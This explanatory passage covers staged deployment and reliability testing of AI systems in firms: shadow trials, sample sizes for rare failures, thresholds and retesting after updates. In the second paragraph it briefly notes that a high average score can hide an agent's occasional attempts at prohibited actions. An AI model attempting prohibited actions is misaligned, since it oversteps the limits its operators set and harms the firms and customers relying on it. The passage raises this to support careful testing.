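A firm can limit the cost of a wrong prediction by deploying a system in stages. An insurer might first have the system check claims alongside its staff but use only the staff's answers, then use the system's answers after human review, and finally let it work alone. In the earlier coverage-check example, an unreviewed system that was right 85% of the time lost $10 a claim, so testing it on 59 live claims would cost about $590. Testing it alongside staff would cost only what the firm spends on running the system and comparing the answers.

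Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a pilot to real use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly advises firms to set minimum results before testing and to run tests repeatedly. It keeps the measures separate because a high average could hide an agent's occasional attempts at prohibited actions. These are researchers' proposals, not official guidance, and neither paper tests whether firms that follow them make fewer mistakes.

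A pilot of ordinary size cannot rule out rare but serious failures. A firm needs to test 2,995 cases without a serious failure to support a claim that such failures happen less than once in a thousand cases. Few firms will test that many before launch, so they still need to monitor the system afterward and limit the damage it can do.

Trial results also go out of date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 25% within months of the test's release in November 2024. A firm that had ruled out AI for such work would soon have needed to test it again. Approved tasks may need retesting too, because an update may introduce errors on tasks the old version did well. The best settings can also change with the model. When Wiedmann and colleagues replaced the Qwen models with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit became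 more important than the instructions.

Researchers don't seem to have measured how long a typical feasibility judgment stays correct, so a firm can't assume its own will hold for a fixed period. It can keep its trial cases and rerun them whenever the model or instructions change. If an update breaks one in ten of the cases a system used to handle, rerunning 30 of them has a 96% chance of revealing at least one failure. That failure could be ordinary variation between runs, so the firm should repeat the case several times on both versions if the old one is still available. It should also rerun the cases that failed before, since some uses it rejected may now work.
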